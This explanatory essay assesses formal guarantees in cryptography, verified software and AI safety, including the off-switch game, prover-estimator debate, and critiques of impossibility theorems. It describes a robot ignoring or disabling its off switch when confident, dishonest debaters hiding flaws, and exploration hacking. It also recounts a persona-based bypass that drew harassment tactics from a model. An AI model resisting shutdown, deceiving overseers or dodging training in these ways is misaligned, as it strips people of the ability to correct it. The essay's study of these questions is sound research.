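Cryptographers call a scheme "provably secure" when they have proved that anyone who breaks it could also solve a problem that seems hard, such as factoring large numbers. In *Another look at "provable security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) argued that this theorem-and-proof style often has limited relevance to real security and frequently leads to misleading papers. They worried partly that practitioners may take the word "proof" to mean complete certainty and stop looking for attacks, although the result covers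 only the attackers and assumptions in the model.

In Bluetooth pairing, two devices agree on a secret key by sending each other a point, a pair of numbers (x, y) on a certain curve. Each device then displays a six-digit code, and the owner confirms that the codes match. If an attacker has altered the points on the way, the codes should differ. Yehuda Lindell published a "rigorous proof of security" for this method in 2009, and Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke the method in 2018.

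Koblitz and Menezes (2019) explain in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* that Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object and assumed that the code depended on all of it. In real devices, the code depended only on the x-coordinate, so an attacker could change the y-coordinate to 0 in both messages without affecting the codes. A quarter of the time, both devices would then end up with the key 0, which the attacker knows. The problem here was that the proof described a slightly different protocol from the one in people's devices, whereas OCB2's proof contained an error.

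A proof can make a system less safe if designers remove parts that seem unnecessary for the proof. Earlier designers of key-agreement methods had added a checking step to stop a known attack. Hugo Krawczyk left that step out of his method because his proof appeared to work without it. The proof turned out to have flaws, and some versions of his method were open to that attack.

The cryptographer Jonathan Katz replied to such criticism that rejecting these proofs for falling short of pure mathematics would be "snobbery at its purest". Koblitz and Menezes agree with him on that, and they list several benefits of proofs. Writing a proof forces designers to be precise. A proof can rule out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. If a step in the proof fails, that may point to a real weakness.

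The Bluetooth case partly supports both sides. People trusted a proof that didn't cover their devices, but anyone could have found the mismatch by comparing Lindell's protocol with the real one, because he had written his down exactly.

### Bugs in verified software

Formally verified software comes with a computer-checked proof that the code meets a specification. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems and found 16 bugs. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of the same data on several computers.

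| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed, whatever the program was |
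| Agreement protocols | 0 | |

Most of these bugs came from a false assumption about something outside the proof. Verdi's developers assumed, for example, that a client's request would always arrive in one piece. One crash even happened inside code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified program. The function was logically correct, but it ran out of memory when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof didn't cover memory use.

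The specification bug in IronFleet is easy to miss because the program behaved correctly. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the part that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this gap and didn't consider it a bug. But it would have been wrong to infer from the word "verified" that each request would run exactly once.

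The proofs did prevent the errors they were meant to prevent. Two of the systems use Paxos and Raft, agreement protocols that are notoriously hard to implement. In a study that took more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none. Users of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The comparison is loose because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users, but finding nothing after such a long search is good evidence in itself.

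IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems and no bugs in its shim layer, so developers can reduce the risk by verifying more of the system. They can also test the boundary between the verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for that boundary that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off.

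Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −8 to the human, and the robot considers these equally likely. Switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1.
- Deferring to a human who always decides correctly is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot gains 4 by deferring because it learns something from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

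Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability q. Deferring is then worth

½ × 10(1 − q) + ½ × (−8)q = 5 − 9q.

This is more than 1 only if q is below 4/9, or about 44%. With a less reliable human, the robot does better by ignoring the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

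A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring to a human who errs with probability q. If it knows the action is worth +10, acting gives 10 and deferring gives 10(1 − q). If it knows the action is worth −8, switching itself off gives 0 and deferring gives −8q. In both cases deferring is worse unless the human never errs, in which case the two options are equal.

Near-certainty is almost as bad. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.82 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 9.98q, so the robot defers only if the human errs less than about 0.8% of the time. That does no harm when the robot's confidence is justified, but people need an off switch most when a robot is confident and wrong. Designers can't fix this by making the robot unsure about everything, because it would be much less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss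 of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The game also leaves a lot out:

- The human has to know more than the robot. If the human also sees only a 50% chance of +10 and a 50% chance of −8, a rational human always allows the action, and deferring is worth 1, the same as acting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies players with limited information.
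- The human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Otherwise, the robot might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.
- Part of the analysis assumes bell-curve beliefs and a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of errors.

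The theorem's largest assumption is that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. People want an off switch mainly because they can't be sure this is true. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for an AI trained on rewards, so the theorem is better read as advice about what to build than as a reason to trust an existing system.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees for whole AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. Above certain thresholds of risk or capability, developers would have to show that their system is safe. The programme has three parts:

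- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a proof that it fails to do so only with some small probability.

The guarantee is no more reliable than the least reliable of the world model, the specification and the verifier. Suppose the verifier confirms that the probability of harm is at most one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the world model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters. The best available bound on the real risk is just over 5%, and tightening the proven bound to one in a billion would barely lower it.

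Dickson's objections, such as the lack of complete rules for biology, mostly concern that 5%. He adds that engineers have understood such limits for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

Advocates accept many of these points but draw a different conclusion. Formal methods have been rare partly because proofs took so much work, and advocates expect AI to greatly reduce that work. They also expect much more powerful attackers, against whom ordinary testing may not be enough. Chip designers already use both methods, proving small parts of a design correct and testing the whole with random inputs. In 2023 engineers reported that splitting up the problem let them verify a circuit for high-precision division in 7.5 hours.

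A world model also doesn't have to predict everything. Engineers could try to prove that a delivery drone stays in its corridor in any wind up to 60 km/h, without predicting the wind. Someone must then make sure the drone lands if the wind exceeds that limit. This approach works when a few measurable limits cover the danger. It's hard to see what the limits would be for an AI that gives people advice or designs molecules.

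The advocates were right that proofs would become easier to produce. Two years after Dickson wrote in August 2024, an AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That progress helps the verifier most. Progress on world models and specifications has been much less visible. Lean, for example, still lacks basic definitions. The 2026 theorem by Bengio and colleagues about honest predictors differs in that it covers only a certain kind of AI and doesn't require a model of the whole world.

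The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes AI-written verified software but argues that it can't replace work on AI safety, partly because an AI limited to producing such software couldn't compete with a generally capable one. That seems right for now, but verified software could still do a lot of good by protecting the computers that a generally capable AI might attack.

### A theorem about AI debate

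People may soon be unable to check many AI answers directly. In a debate, one AI defends an answer and another challenges it. They split the disputed claim into subclaims, choose one, and repeat until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, but the debater claims it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the 100 claims is false. But finding a false one means factoring the number, which may be infeasible, so the honest opponent has to guess.

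*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. Later rounds, and finally a human judge, settle the bets. In the example, the estimator can give each range about a 99% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it has no good bet to make.

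The theorem uses a number ρ that measures how fragile an argument is. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most t, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρt. A proof that needs all five of its steps has ρ = 5. If a claim needs only a majority of five supporting facts, and all five are true, then three have to fail together, and ρ is 5/3. For a debate with d levels of splitting, the theorem has two parts:

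- Suppose a prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its arguments are stable, meaning that they meet the limit set by ρ. An honest strategy then earns it at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover, there is an estimator of limited size that holds the prover's average reward to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is a small margin chosen in advance.

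The prover therefore gets more reward for honesty than for frequent lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if training reaches an equilibrium, in which the prover does as well as it can against an estimator that responds as well as it can, the prover correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions. The number ε can be as small as one likes, but a smaller ε requires a larger estimator and assumptions that fail less often.

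Only the first part needs stable arguments. Without them, the protocol may reject true answers, but it still doesn't reward false ones. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the error, so anyone citing the theorem should check which version they have.

Ignoring constant factors, the proof allows the estimator q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² steps, each of which can consult the prover, where q is the number of subclaims per split and n is the length of the question in bits. Take q = 5, d = 10, ρ = 2, a question of 1,000 bits, and ε = 1%, which makes η about 0.000005. The estimator then needs about 7 × 10^20 steps, although the debate has only about 10 million claims at the bottom. A far smaller estimator may work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. The proof also constructs the estimator by a procedure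 that needs the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run that procedure. Koblitz and Menezes warn about both problems in cryptography, where some bounds mean nothing at practical sizes and some algorithms exist but nobody can construct them.

Experiments would have to establish the remaining conditions.

| Condition | What experiments would have to show |
|---|---|
| The prover knows the answer to every subclaim | It answers correctly when asked about each part separately |
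| True answers have stable arguments | Honest provers can find such arguments for real questions |
| The human judge is right about the final claims | Mistakes are rare, and provers can't steer debates towards them |
| The estimator can use what the prover knows | A stronger prover can't hide flaws from it |
| Training reaches the equilibrium | Further training of either side changes little |

In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes praised the technical work but said it doesn't solve the original examples of unfindable flaws, a problem she had described in 2020. She also pointed out that the stability condition excludes arguments in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs every step. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't much change people's view of how serious the problem is. He also said the estimator must know what the prover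 knows, a condition that a much stronger prover would violate.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate in this way about reading-comprehension questions. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's behaviour barely changed. Subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the rewards and how training works, and say that small scale isn't the whole explanation, though they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power as likely causes. The experiments also used other AI models in place of the human judge. Guan and Hou don't regard their result as a refutation, and it is weak evidence about today's much stronger models. It does show that researchers can prove an equilibrium exists without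 knowing how to reach it.

Even with a successful experiment, a safety argument would need further support. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a four-step argument that a debate-trained AI could safely do research inside an AI company. The theorem supports only the second step, that an AI at equilibrium is rarely wrong. The argument also needs to show that training came close to equilibrium, that the AI stays honest in use, and that its setting can tolerate a few errors.

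The first could fail if a model deliberately avoids trying strategies that training would reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. As one test, Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the prover and continuing to train the estimator. If the prover's reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence against exploration hacking. They don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet.

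### Questions for anyone who offers a guarantee

1. How does the system in your proof differ from the one you ship? In Bluetooth's case, the difference was one coordinate.
2. Which software, devices and people does the proof take on trust, and who has tested them?
3. If you deliberately disable a safeguard, does the proof fail? If it still passes, it doesn't cover that safeguard.
4. What number does the bound give for a system of this size?
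5. What evidence supports each assumption about the outside world, and what would you expect to see if it were false?
6. Who checks that the conditions still hold after release, and what does the system do when one of them fails? For the drone, a good answer would name the wind sensor, the person who maintains it, and the place where the drone lands.

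## Two theorems assessed from start to finish

In *The Alignment Trap* (June 2025), Jasper Yao argues that safe machine learning is logically impossible. In October 2026, Mattsson, Conitzer and colleagues proved that an AI giving public advice faces a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Both are impossibility papers, but the five checks give very different results for them.

Yao starts from an "Enumeration Paradox". People use machine learning because nobody can list all the rules of safe behaviour, yet training a safe system supposedly takes examples that only such a list could supply. The same argument would imply that no system can be trained to recognise cats, since nobody can list the rules for that either. But people can label photographs of cats without such a list, so the paper's case depends on its theorems.

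### Must the permitted error shrink to zero?

Theorem 4.3 concerns an AI's capability C and its error rate ε. P(C) is the highest probability of catastrophe that society will tolerate at capability C, and f(ε) is the probability of catastrophe resulting from an error rate of ε. The permitted error is the largest ε for which f(ε) is at most P(C). In this notation, the theorem is that if P(C) is strictly decreasing, the permitted error approaches zero as C grows without limit.

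Under the definition of "approaches zero", the permitted error can be positive at every level of capability an AI reaches, so the theorem never requires a perfect AI.

The proof fails because a quantity can keep decreasing without approaching zero. Take

P(C) = 0.1 + 1/(10 + C).

This is 0.2 when C is 0 and 0.11 when C is 90, and it never falls below 0.1. If f(ε) = ε, the permitted error never falls below 0.1 either. Yao's appendix avoids this case by using a stronger premise than the theorem's stated assumption, namely that potential damage grows without limit and forces the tolerated risk down to zero.

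Even the stronger premise isn't enough. Suppose people can catch and reverse isolated errors, so that f(ε) is zero for error rates up to 1%. Then an error rate of 1% is always permitted, even if society tolerates no risk. The appendix excludes this case only by describing risk as "non-trivial".

Two added assumptions repair the theorem:

1. The tolerated risk P(C) falls to zero as capability grows.
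2. Every error rate above zero brings some probability of catastrophe.

Any positive error rate brings some risk, and the tolerated risk eventually falls below that level. From then on, neither that error rate nor any higher one is permitted, because f never decreases.

The first assumption is doubtful in the real world. If people tolerate a fixed expected loss, the probability they tolerate falls as the possible damage rises, but the damage that AI can do on one planet has a maximum. People may also accept some risk for the benefits of a more capable AI. Whether the second assumption holds depends on the safeguards around the AI, such as backups and human approval. Yao correctly calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, with one error in a billion, will make an error every 11.6 days, but counts every error as a catastrophe.

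In practice, the repaired theorem implies that safety standards should tighten as AI becomes more dangerous, which most people would accept without a theorem.

### Do safe policies have measure zero?

A neural network's parameters are a list of numbers, so each network is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Measure extends the ideas of length, area and volume to such spaces. A line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area, so it has measure zero, and a point chosen at random on the sheet has no chance of landing on it. Yao's Theorem 5.1 is the claim that "robustly ε-safe" networks likewise have measure zero among ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network.

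The definition of "robustly ε-safe" has little to do with safety. A network qualifies if every input is at least ε from the decision boundary, where the network's decision changes. A network that agrees to every request, including harmful ones, can qualify because its decision never changes. The definition can also exclude a network that correctly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, if some requests lie within ε of the boundary.

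The proof fails on a network with a single parameter b. The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the network outputs x + b if that is positive and 0 otherwise. It refuses a request whenever the output is positive. The decision changes at x = −b, so if b is positive, every input is at least b away from the boundary. If ε = 0.5, every network with b ≥ 0.5 is robustly safe. These values of b include the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, which has length 1, so their measure isn't zero.

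Yao's mistake is in the step from "a small change can reduce the safety margin" to "a small change can make the network unsafe". Reducing b from 2 to 1.99 reduces the margin, but the network is still safe. Yao even states in the proof that the margin changes continuously, so a network with a positive margin stays safe under small enough changes.

Another theorem in the appendix is meant to extend the result to every positive error tolerance. When δ is smaller than ε, the policies with an error of at most δ are a subset of those with an error of at most ε, but the proof assumes the reverse. An extreme case also shows the problem, because every policy passes if the tolerance is 100%.

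Yao's own simulation also counts against the claim, though Yao presents it as support. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If such policies had measure zero, the sample should have contained none. Safe policies may be far rarer among large networks, but a rare set can still have positive measure.

A separate counting theorem does give a positive fraction, but it assumes that only one possible behaviour is safe. With 10 yes-or-no inputs there are 1,024 possible messages, and only about one in 10^308 possible behaviours is safe. If safety instead requires a refusal for 10 of those messages and allows any answer to the rest, one behaviour in 1,024 is safe.

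### Does training pick policies at random?

Even if safe networks were extremely rare, training might still find them. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated that random parameters have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of giving a model that behaves almost identically to Pythia 31M, a small language model. Yet ordinary training produced Pythia, because each step moves the parameters towards better predictions.

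Volume may still matter. Scherlis and Belrose think that among networks that fit the training data, training tends to favour the kinds that take up more of the parameter space. If so, it would be useful to know what share of the networks that fit the data are safe, but Yao's theorem doesn't address this.

Yao also claims that a typical training path will never meet the safe set if that set is "thin", for instance because it has measure zero. Measure zero is not enough, because a line across a field has no area, yet anyone who walks from one side to the other crosses it. The appendix therefore assumes that the safe set is thinner than that, and adds an axiom that is nearly the whole conclusion, namely that paths starting outside the set never enter it. Yao says a Lean verification of the core theorems is in progress, but Lean would accept this theorem whether or not the axiom describes real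 training.

Failing to land exactly in the set might not matter anyway. A ball rolling into a bowl gets as close as we like to the lowest point, even though that point has no area. Elsewhere Yao assumes that small changes in parameters cause small changes in error, so a network close enough to a perfectly safe one would have a very small error.

### What survives of *The Alignment Trap*

The best surviving result is that verifying safety is hard in the worst case. For any logical formula with m yes-or-no variables, one can build a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The policy is safe on every input if and only if the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly for every formula, so nobody knows a fast way to verify every policy.

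Yao extends this to positive error tolerances, but only those below 1/2^m, the error rate of a policy that fails on a single input. The paper says that society will demand error rates of at most one in a billion, and that this tolerance falls within the intractable region. But 1/2^30 is less than one in a billion, so the theorem covers that tolerance only for inputs of 29 bits or fewer. There are at most 537 million such inputs, so a computer could try them all. For longer inputs, three billion random tests without an error would give about 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. An attacker could still search for inputs that fail, as with the chatbot filter.

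*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives separate support for worst-case hardness. It shows that deciding the safety of one fixed agent can be PSPACE-complete, even if the agent has only trivial tools and the verifier can read its description.

Two more modest results are also correct. First, as in Agarwal's theorem, for any finite set of tests, some unsafe policy passes them all. Second, random real-world data rarely includes rare disasters. Seeing a one-in-a-million event takes about a million independent samples on average, but developers can write or simulate examples of such events.

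Other theorems can be rejected quickly. In one, a policy has a hidden trap that supposedly takes exponential time to detect, but ten random tests would reveal it with a probability above 99.9%, because it causes a catastrophe on about half of all inputs. Another states that for any list of alignment techniques, some policy defeats them all. This is false if the list includes a technique that replaces every policy with one that refuses everything.

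Later authors have cited the paper in very different ways. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, credits Yao with proving that safe policies have measure zero and with establishing that alignment rests on a "fundamental logical contradiction". Großmann (2026), in a November position paper, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, says only that Yao "identifies settings" in which verifying a stringent safety requirement is coNP-complete, and adds that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Großmann's restatement is accurate, even though the stronger claims could have been used to support Großmann's own argument that alignment is unsolvable.

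### Advice that attackers can read

Conitzer and colleagues begin with an example in which they asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they posed as someone who feared such treatment, it listed tactics such as undermining a person in front of others. Could a cleverer answer have helped only users who really had that fear?

The model is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A defender and an attacker each choose an action without seeing the other's choice. Both know the payoffs but may be unable to calculate the best way to play. An AI can calculate it, but both players hear its advice.

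Suppose a guard can protect one of two warehouses and a burglar can attack one. An attack on the unguarded warehouse costs the owner $3 million in the east or $1 million in the west. The guard's best plan is to protect the east with probability 3/4, so that either attack costs $750,000 on average. This is her maximin strategy, which gives her the best result she can guarantee. The burglar's equivalent is called the minimax strategy.

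Anyone who knows the guard's plan can work out the burglar's:

1. Both attacks do equally well against the guard's plan, so the burglar can mix them.
2. The burglar's mix must make the two warehouses equally good to guard. Otherwise the guard could gain by changing plan.
3. If the burglar attacks the east with probability q, guarding the east loses 1 − q on average and guarding the west loses 3q, in millions. These are equal when q = 1/4.

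The same method works for games with thousands of actions, using more equations. In almost all games, called "generic" games, the equations have exactly one solution. Solving them belongs to a class of problems called DET, which many processors can solve very quickly by dividing the work. Working out the burglar's plan from scratch is probably harder to divide.

The main theorem covers all generic zero-sum games. It assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, and every problem in DET, but nothing harder. Then three requirements can't all hold:

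- *Maximal helpfulness.* In every game, the defender learns enough to compute her maximin strategy.
- *Non-maximal harmfulness.* In at least one game, the attacker doesn't learn enough to compute his minimax strategy.
- *No situational awareness.* Both players get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The phrase "at least one game" has a small problem. A program can always store the answer to one particular game, so "cannot compute" only makes sense for infinitely many games. Reading the second requirement as a claim about infinitely many games fixes this, and the proof still works.

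In the proof, the attacker repeats the defender's calculation to get her strategy, then solves the equations to get his own. If the attacker can't solve the games alone, any two of the requirements can hold together: the AI can advise only the defender, advise everyone, or say nothing.

### What counts as harm?

The headline is least justified where it relies on the definition of harm. Advice counts as maximally harmful if it lets the attacker play optimally in every game, even if the defender is better off than before.

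Conitzer and colleagues give another game that shows this. A defender divides teams of different strengths between two targets, and an attacker with half the teams' total strength hits one. The stronger side at that target scores 1 and the other loses 1. A tie is settled at random at one target and goes to the defender at the other. Finding an exactly even split can be very hard when there are many teams. If an even split exists but the defender can't find it, the best average score she can guarantee is 0. If the AI publishes the split, she can guarantee 1/3. The attacker also learns how to play optimally, so by the theorem's definition this advice harms the defender, although her guarantee has improved.

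A maximin strategy always gives this kind of protection in a zero-sum game. The people at risk are those who never see the advice or don't follow it, because they may now face a better-informed attacker. For a real chatbot this group could be large, but the theorem doesn't measure the group's losses.

### How close is a deployed assistant?

| Assumption | Does it hold for a deployed assistant? | Verdict |
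|---|---|---|
| Advice can't depend on who is asking | Nearly, for anonymous users. Not where developers vet users | Essential: private advice escapes the theorem |
| The AI gives the defender full help in every game | No, since assistants refuse some requests | Essential |
| One side's gain is the other's loss | Rarely. A burglar and an owner would both rather avoid a fire | Treat as essential, since the proof uses it |
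| The attacker can do every calculation the defender can | Often, especially if both have computers | Essential: a secret key held only by the defender breaks it |
| The attacker can't solve the game alone | Not if the payoffs fit in a table that a laptop can handle | Without it, the conflict has nothing to do with the advice |
| The AI has unlimited computing power | No | Removable: the proof works for advice from any source |

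The game with the teams partly answers the objection about laptops, because a powerful computer may still be unable to find an even split of many teams.

The practical ways around the theorem involve dropping one of its requirements. Conitzer and colleagues suggest vetting users, as some developers already do for their newest models, or asking follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily. Attackers can respond by inventing experiences or behaving well for several conversations first. The AI could also give less exact advice, but competition pushes developers to satisfy users.

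Public advice can favour defenders. In a second model, the AI knows a fact that neither player knows. One example has four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation lets the defender win, and in the other two it lets the attacker win. If the AI always announces the situation, the defender's average chance of winning is 1/2, the same as with no advice. If it announces only the first two, her average chance rises to 3/4. Assistants can try something similar. When the researchers asked Claude for advice that would help only a sincere user, its suggestions included keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted manager.

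An AI's silence can also give information away. In another, non-zero-sum example, the AI reveals when a defender is strong, so attackers infer that any defender it doesn't identify as strong is weak. The average defender's payoff drops from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it. A developer can avoid this if it can commit in advance to revealing nothing about who is strong.

### Writing the verdict

A verdict should include the version of the paper, because authors sometimes correct their theorems, followed by five entries. Here are the entries for two of the theorems above.

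| | Yao's measure-zero theorem | The public-advice theorem of Conitzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | Among ReLU networks, those with every input at least ε from the decision boundary have measure zero | In generic zero-sum games, public advice can't let the defender play optimally in every game while leaving the attacker unable to in some |
| Status of the proof | Invalid, and the statement is false: a network with one parameter is a counterexample | Sound when checked by hand, with one small repair to the second requirement |
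| Essential assumptions | None of those stated can save it | Public advice, full help in every game, and an attacker who can match the defender's calculations |
| What follows | Nothing about whether training can produce a safe AI | A developer who can't tell users apart should expect full help for defenders to reach attackers too |
| What would change the verdict | A proof that few of the networks that fit the training data are safe, with evidence that training doesn't favour those few | A version that measures the victims' losses, or trials with real attackers and defenders |

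The entry for Theorem 4.3 would be "false as stated, true with two added assumptions". The last row matters because it shows the next reader what evidence to look for.

### Combining confidence across the links

Suppose the headline is "A public chatbot cannot fully help defenders without seriously helping attackers." A reader of Conitzer and colleagues might be 95% sure that the proof is sound, 80% sure that the conclusion would matter if it applied, 30% sure that the theorem's "harm" amounts to serious help, and 50% sure that the assumptions fit the chatbot. These numbers are only illustrative. If the links are independent, the probability that all four hold is

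0.95 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this product method to arguments that an AI is safe to release. It also uses a "sum of doubts", which adds the probabilities that each part of the argument fails and subtracts the total from 1. For a seven-part fragment of an argument, both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall.

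Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a lower bound on the probability that every link holds. This bound is valid whether or not the links are independent, although Barrett and colleagues say it assumes independence. In the chatbot example the doubts add up to 1.45, so the bound is below zero and useless. The probability can't exceed that of the weakest link, 30%, so without knowing how the links are related, the reader can only say that it lies between 0 and 30%.

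The links may well be related. An author who was careless with definitions may have been careless in the proof. One link holding can also make another less likely to hold. Developers are more likely to vet users when the possible harm is large, so the assumption of anonymity tends to fail where the conclusion matters most. The solution is to estimate each link assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying the estimates is then correct even if the links aren't independent. If the assumptions have only a 20% chance of fitting in the cases where the other links hold, the result falls from 11% to about 5%.

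The 11% is the probability that this argument establishes the headline, which can be true even if the argument fails. Suppose other evidence, such as experience with jailbreaks, would make the reader 60% sure of the headline if the theorem didn't apply. The headline's overall probability is then 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.6, or about 64%, so the theorem adds about four percentage points.

Similarly, Yao's errors don't show that safe AI is possible, or even that safe networks are common. Someone who thought alignment was very hard before reading *The Alignment Trap* can reasonably still think so if their reasons didn't depend on its failed theorems.
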